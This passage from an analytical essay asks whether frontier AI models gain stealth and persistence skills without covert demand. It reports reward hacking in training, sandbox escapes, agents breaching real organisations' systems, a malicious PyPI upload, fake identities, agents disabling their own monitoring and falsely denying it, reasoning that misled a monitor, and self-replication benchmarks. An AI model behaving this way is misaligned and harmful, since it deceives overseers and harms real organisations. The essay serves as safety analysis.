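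*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) provides the best evidence about whether a student also learns to conceal such habits. The researchers used 14 versions of a Llama model that others had trained to have a secret quirk, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests, and to deny having it. They trained ordinary copies of Llama, the students, on each version's answers to everyday questions, then asked the students questions such as what made them different from other AI assistants.

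The students were much worse than their teachers at hiding their quirks. With the most direct of three sets of instructions, students admitted to the quirk 65% of the time on average, compared with 22% for their teachers. With the least direct, the figures were 16% and 4%. The students' figures are the highest they reached at any point in training, and for some quirks the rate later fell. Prasanna and colleagues think this is because the student learns the quirk faster than it learns to hide it. If so, a long enough campaign could also transfer some of the concealment.

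This route probably matters little for the Chinese companies. The extra admissions largely disappeared when the student and teacher came from different pre-trained models, and Qwen and Kimi don't share a pre-trained model with Claude. Prasanna and colleagues also let the student see the probabilities behind each word of the teacher's answers, which strengthened the effect, whereas Claude's customers see only text. The teachers had only learned to deny their quirks, and a misaligned model that could tell when someone was testing it might pass on its habits differently.

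### Whose demand is behind the copying?

The companies doing the copying hide behind false identities, as criminals and spies do, but they want to sell better models, and they copied the skills that ordinary customers pay for. Xiaomi may have organised its campaign around a product launch. It offered a new model free to developers around the world, saved their sessions, and started most of its copying just as the trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial to support the copying.

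Some users of the resulting models are police or soldiers. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, including those from the probable Chinese military user and the person handling Russian defence data. DeepSeek also forwarded requests from engineers building a case management system for a city police force in China. One of their tools used national identity numbers to compare people's movements with police records.

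These users wanted help analysing video, matching records and running databases, which any commercial customer might want too. They weren't asking for stealth and, as far as anyone knows, had no part in the copying.

Covert users' requests may have affected training. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges it relayed to Claude and used them to train its models. If a spy had asked Kimi to disguise malware, Moonshot could have passed the request to Claude, saved the answer and trained the next Kimi on it. But Claude refuses many openly malicious requests, and Anthropic doesn't report any relayed request for help with hiding.

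The US government sees more state involvement. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six companies of copying American models since at least late 2024. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. According to CyberScoop, they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Even if the Chinese government knew about the copying and welcomed it, it may not have asked for it, and it is even less likely to have asked for models that hide.

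### The dispute over the accusations

The accused companies have said little in public. 林 (2026) reports in a Taiwanese news article, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the relayed requests and that DeepSeek didn't answer questions sent outside office hours. Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's June letter, according to The Edge Singapore.

China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a normal technique that developers everywhere use, and had earlier said that many American companies had used Chinese models in the same way. The newspaper added that the three agencies' advisory gave no evidence. In June, its article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against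 Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) had quoted Tian Feng as saying that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian once headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months after the article.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in making these accusations. In its June letter, it complained that rivals were avoiding the research and training costs that American developers pay. In its February post, it used the accusations to argue for restricting chip exports to China, a policy that would hold back its competitors. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Bloomberg that the company uses distillation to improve its own models, and that the problem is copying without permission.

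These interests don't make the accusations false. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same activity. Some of the account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But Anthropic published only totals and descriptions, so outsiders can't check the figures against the underlying records.

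At least one US government accusation of copying looks doubtful. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that Moonshot had copied American models, including Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee's sarcastic reply that Fable had been public for only two weeks when K3 came out. Anthropic's September report gives the Fable claim little support, because it describes Moonshot using mainly Opus models and mentions attempts to copy Fable only in connection with Zhipu. The employee's reply doesn't rule out copying from older Claude models, which Anthropic had accused Moonshot of since February.

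Several AI experts whom Shen quotes also argued that a model's output isn't copyrighted, so copying it can't be theft of intellectual property. The legal question matters a great deal to the companies, but it doesn't change which skills a student model learns from the output.

### New stealth, or existing ability in more places?

The known campaigns moved existing abilities from one model to another. The companies asked Claude for code, reasoning and graded answers, and even Zhipu's hacking challenges drew on abilities an American model already had. There is no public evidence that any of the companies trained a student model to hide.

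Copying could still help a company train a stealthier model later. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its practice environments for reinforcement learning. If a company rewarded its model for avoiding detection in such an environment, the model could become stealthier than the one it was copied from. The added stealth would come from the company's own training, but copying would have made the model capable enough to benefit from that training.

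Copying frontier models affects covert users mainly by improving the models they can already get. If it helps open-weight models catch up with closed ones sooner, criminals and spies have even less reason to pay for training. This supports premise 1, that covert users mostly use existing models, though it is bad for the people they attack.

Copying a model doesn't change the original's weights, but to make copying harder, Anthropic now has Claude show customers a summary of its internal reasoning instead of the full version. This makes it a little harder for outside researchers to check whether Claude is hiding something, though Anthropic can presumably still read the full reasoning.

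If one of the copying companies reached the frontier, its police and military customers could then tell a frontier developer openly what they wanted, as American agencies already can.

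## Do frontier models gain these skills without any covert demand?

Frontier models could learn to hide and to keep a foothold while learning something else, even if no spy or criminal ever influences their developers. Events in 2026 are evidence against the stronger conclusion, which holds that frontier models will lack stealth and persistence unless covert users pay for them. That evidence covers several of the skills involved, though probably not the hardest kinds of hiding.

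### What long software tasks reward

A typical exercise gives a coding agent a faulty program and a set of automatic tests. The agent may take hundreds of steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. It earns a reward only if the tests pass at the end, so it gets nothing for giving up at the first error message.

This strongly favours agents that keep going. Suppose a task has n steps, something goes wrong at each step with probability q, and the agent recovers with probability r. Its chance of finishing the task is then

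(1 − q(1 − r))^n

If a task has 100 steps and each has a 5% chance of going wrong, an agent that never recovers finishes 0.6% of its tasks, while one that recovers nine times out of ten finishes 61%. Training therefore makes recovery far more common, whether the agent retries the same command or finds another way to get the same result.

But a security restriction can keep an agent from its reward, just as a missing file can. If the scoring rule checks only the final result, the agent gets the same reward for getting around the restriction as for solving the problem properly. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get around limits on its network access as a shortcut in about 0.05% of training episodes, and tried to gain more access than it had in about 0.2%. These rates are low, but a million episodes would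 include about 500 attempts on the network limits and 2,000 attempts to gain access.

Cheating gives a model some practice at hiding its behavior from overseers. METR found more than 100 solutions in its tests that it judged to be cheating. If the scoring rule detects cheating during training, the model gets no reward, so the cheating that survives tends to be the kind the rule misses. Cheating might also make the model behave worse in general, as fine-tuning on insecure code did in the emergent misalignment experiments.

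Agents also learn to keep notes from long tasks. An agent finishing a week-long software migration needs a record of its progress, so a developer may end up training the model to do the record-keeping that GTG-10007's scaffold did.

Coding skill carries over to intrusion more directly because much of the work is the same. To fix a flaw, a programmer finds the input that triggers it and traces what happens in the computer's memory. An attacker takes the same steps, then uses the findings to exploit the flaw. System administrators set programs to restart after a reboot and install keys for logging back in, and intruders use the same mechanisms to keep access to a victim's machines.

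| Ability | Ordinary work that practises part of it | What ordinary work leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth towards targets | Revising code until an automatic checker accepts it | Defenders who are looking for an intruder |
| Stealth towards overseers | Passing a check without doing the work it was meant to verify | Investigators who suspect something and ask questions |
| Persistence in a victim's system | Setting up services and login keys that survive a reboot | Defenders who try to remove them |
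| Persistence of the agent itself | Saving progress, resuming long jobs and installing software on rented servers | People who try to shut the agent down |

### Mythos Preview's hacking ability

The most striking example of this carry-over is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic shared through Project Glasswing in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have its hacking abilities, and attributes them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

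The improvement was sudden. When the researchers asked an earlier model, Opus 4.6, to turn flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In a second test, the models attacked about 7,000 entry points in open-source software, and the researchers graded the worst crash from each attempt on a scale of 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 got no higher than level 3, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

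The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, the isolated environment that contains damage when an exploit works, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Mythos Preview also failed to break into a Linux system from outside, even after several thousand scans of the system's core code. It did much better when it already had an ordinary user's access to the machine, combining two, three or sometimes four flaws to take full control.

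Some of the model's exploits provide something like persistence and stealth, though they weren't designed to. In one, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers, and used it to add an attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in with full privileges. The key is stored on disk, so the attacker's access would normally survive a reboot or a password change. The model had been asked only for an exploit that would show how serious the flaw was, and adding a key was a convenient way to prove control.

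In an exploit for Linux, the model set a flag that stopped the system from logging a warning. It did this to make the attack work, because logging the warning would have made the system read data that the exploit had not set up. An investigator might still take the flag for an attempt to hide, and an attacker who copied the exploit would still leave slightly less evidence in the logs.

None of these tests measured how well the model could hide from a target. The model worked in a container cut off from the internet, with no defenders and no limit on how often it could fail. The researchers ran it about a thousand times on one operating system, for under $20,000. An attacker can do the same on a private copy of the victim's software, and then needs only one attempt on the real network. Skill at finding flaws can therefore reduce how much stealth an intruder needs, even if the model gets no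 better at hiding.

Outside evidence supports the results better than it supports Anthropic's explanation of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared scores on about fifteen hacking benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in developing exploits. Those scores can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. The word "explicitly" doesn't rule out training tasks that included some security work, and a company has an obvious interest in not appearing to have built a hacking model on purpose.

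The stronger conclusion hardly depends on the exact explanation, though. If Anthropic had trained the model on security problems, the most likely reason would be lawful demand from defenders. Either way, the model became very good at intrusion without any known money or request from a covert user. Later models continued the trend. Mythos 5.2, released in November, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

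### Can an agent copy itself and keep running?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tried to measure how well an AI agent can keep itself running. Its benchmark, *RepliBench*, has 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover getting money and computing power, copying out a model's weights, installing the copy on another machine, and keeping it running there for a long time.

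The original tests, published in 2025, covered five frontier models. The models could rent servers from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and copy out weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies require, and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. With ten tries at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success on 15 of the 20 task families, or nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks.

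UK AISI repeated the tests with newer models in the third quarter of 2025, and two of them succeeded more than 60% of the time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* stresses that the improvement appeared only in controlled, simplified environments. Many of the banks and cloud companies in the tests are simulations. A model could also pass every task separately and still fail to combine them, as UK AISI points out, so the benchmark is better at showing that a model can't replicate itself than at showing that it can.

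These scores are more than a year old and probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do. Setting up software that runs reliably on a remote server is a normal engineering job that customers want done well, so ordinary training will probably improve it. Ordinary training is less likely to improve models' ability to get around identity checks, because few honest customers want an agent that does this.

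Even so, Claude Mythos 5 has already tried to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address during a hacking test in 2026. Anthropic reports that the model tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free, disposable email service. It was trying to finish the test and did not try to copy itself, but it was practising something that self-replication would require.

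### Agents that did harm nobody asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed serious misbehaviour by their own agents in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test. The models then entered Hugging Face's internal systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and that they also entered customers' environments at other AI infrastructure companies.

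Another group of OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a German-language site about coding. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports over 15,000 edits, starting in mid-May. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The company called it misalignment, similar to cases it had already disclosed (Fortune, 2026).

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026).

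Anthropic looked for similar cases among its own models. It searched about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and later widened the search to about 481 million. It found four incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, all during hacking exercises built by one outside partner. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

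The most serious case involved Mythos 5. After finding its disposable email address, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database.

AISI had a similar experience when it gave the same model, Mythos 5, a hacking challenge with the internet deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. According to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), the model created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub.

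No covert user is known to have asked for any of this. But the models in the hacking exercises had been told to attack something, so their skill and effort are less surprising than their choice of targets. These cases are good evidence that frontier models can break into real systems, but weaker evidence that a model doing office work would try to.

### Were the agents hiding?

The intrusions provide little evidence that the models are good at hiding from their targets. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), but Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it did. Many organisations monitor their networks poorly, so an intruder can go unnoticed without being good at hiding. The fake identities in AISI's test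 are a better example of stealth because they deceived the people who might have stopped the model.

The agents were extremely persistent, but mostly in pursuing their tasks. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean the tendency to keep trying to finish a task even when this could do harm. An agent can have this tendency without resisting shutdown. In one incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task, which is close to the opposite of resisting shutdown.

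Two cases that OpenAI described in October more directly concern stealth towards overseers. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this could be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

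If that guess is right, the agents treated the monitoring as another obstacle to finishing the task, much as other agents treated network limits during training. The false denial is harder to explain this way, because an agent that merely misunderstood its permissions could have admitted what it had done. There are too few cases to tell whether the denial was a confused answer or an attempt to deceive.

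Mythos 5 also misled a monitor, possibly without trying to. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would have caught the attack through PyPI. The monitor would have missed the attack because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise it as a sign of a real system.

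When the researchers questioned the model afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic nonetheless found no evidence that the model had tried to evade oversight during the attack. Self-deception, if that is a fair description, can get past a monitor as well as a deliberate lie can, and it would be a form of stealth that arose without customers wanting it or developers intending it.

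Anthropic reports that frontier models in simulated workplaces have sometimes altered records or hidden changes from their human supervisors. So models show some stealth towards supervisors without covert demand, but much less reliably than they show skill at breaking into systems.

### Skills that may need an opponent

Models may never learn the harder kinds of stealth from ordinary training, because nobody in ordinary tasks is trying to detect the agent. A programmer's tests check whether the code works and don't penalise conspicuous searches or repeated failed logins. Employers also ask agents to log their actions and explain their changes, which is the opposite of stealth.

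This fits the earlier tests, in which agents were often indiscreet in *StealthBench* and did much worse against AI defenders. Agents got far better at breaking into software over the same period, so general training may teach this skill much better than it teaches stealth.

Learning to stay in a network for months would be harder still. An intruder finds out within seconds that an exploit has failed, but may not find out for weeks, if ever, that a login looked suspicious. To train a model on this, somebody would have to deliberately build a network with defenders and run it long enough to see what they noticed, because coding practice doesn't provide that kind of feedback.

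For the same reason, ordinary work may teach a model how to install a key that survives a reboot, but not how to keep access while an expert is removing every key. Similarly, every customer benefits from an agent that can resume after a crash, but hardly any benefit from one that can survive an attempt to shut it down.

A more capable model might work out some of these skills without practice. It could reason about what a defender records, and its pre-training data includes many investigators' reports on how intruders were caught. Mythos Preview gained its hacking skill within one generation of models, so stealth might also improve quickly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", but lists sudden changes with scale among the things that could make this assessment wrong.

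Newer evidence from models in use is mildly reassuring. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no long-term strategic deception and no evasion of oversight. An outside tester did catch the model exploiting a flaw in its sandbox to read files, which Anthropic considered minor. But monitoring can only find concealment it can recognise, and Mythos 5's reasoning had already proved capable of misleading a monitor.

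### Less willing, but not less able

Safety training can make a model less inclined to use these skills. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests this. The Siren evaluation gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models.

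Pogorelec reports results for individual models in what appears to be the same test. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The rate fell by 92% from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, even though Mythos 5.2 is better at finding flaws than any other model Anthropic has released.

The model therefore became more able to find a way out but less inclined to. That is reassuring for anyone who runs it with its safety training intact, but it doesn't support the stronger conclusion, which is about whether the skills exist. Someone who obtained the weights and removed that training would presumably still have a model that could find a way out.

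Simple precautions also help. O'Rahilly and Kaviani told models where the sandbox ended and what the rules were, gave them a way to report weaknesses, and had a separate system check their actions. These measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. Many of the earlier escapes may have come as much from unclear limits as from deliberate attempts to break them.

Anthropic's findings on the origin of the biased reasoning also complicate the idea that training for long tasks caused it. The company found examples in records of reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, though one would expect them to if the tasks rewarded biased reasoning. Adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour made biased reasoning rarer. Anthropic found no single cause and is still removing training tasks that encourage misbehaviour, so the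 question remains open.

Nobody knows how well these improvements carry over to real work. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. According to Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let this influence a real choice, in 43% of the audit records. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

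Awareness of being tested could bias the results in either direction. A model might behave well because it has noticed the test, which would make the 3.1% too optimistic, but a model that thinks nothing is real may also behave worse. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran newer models through it. Mythos 5 had been willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In every case the newer models first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

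The models might have stopped if the targets had been real, in which case the 30% is too pessimistic. Mythos 5's behavior is a reason to doubt this. It also wrote that its surroundings were simulated, while it was breaking into a real company. It continued when the researchers edited the record to make the danger clearer, and stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet.
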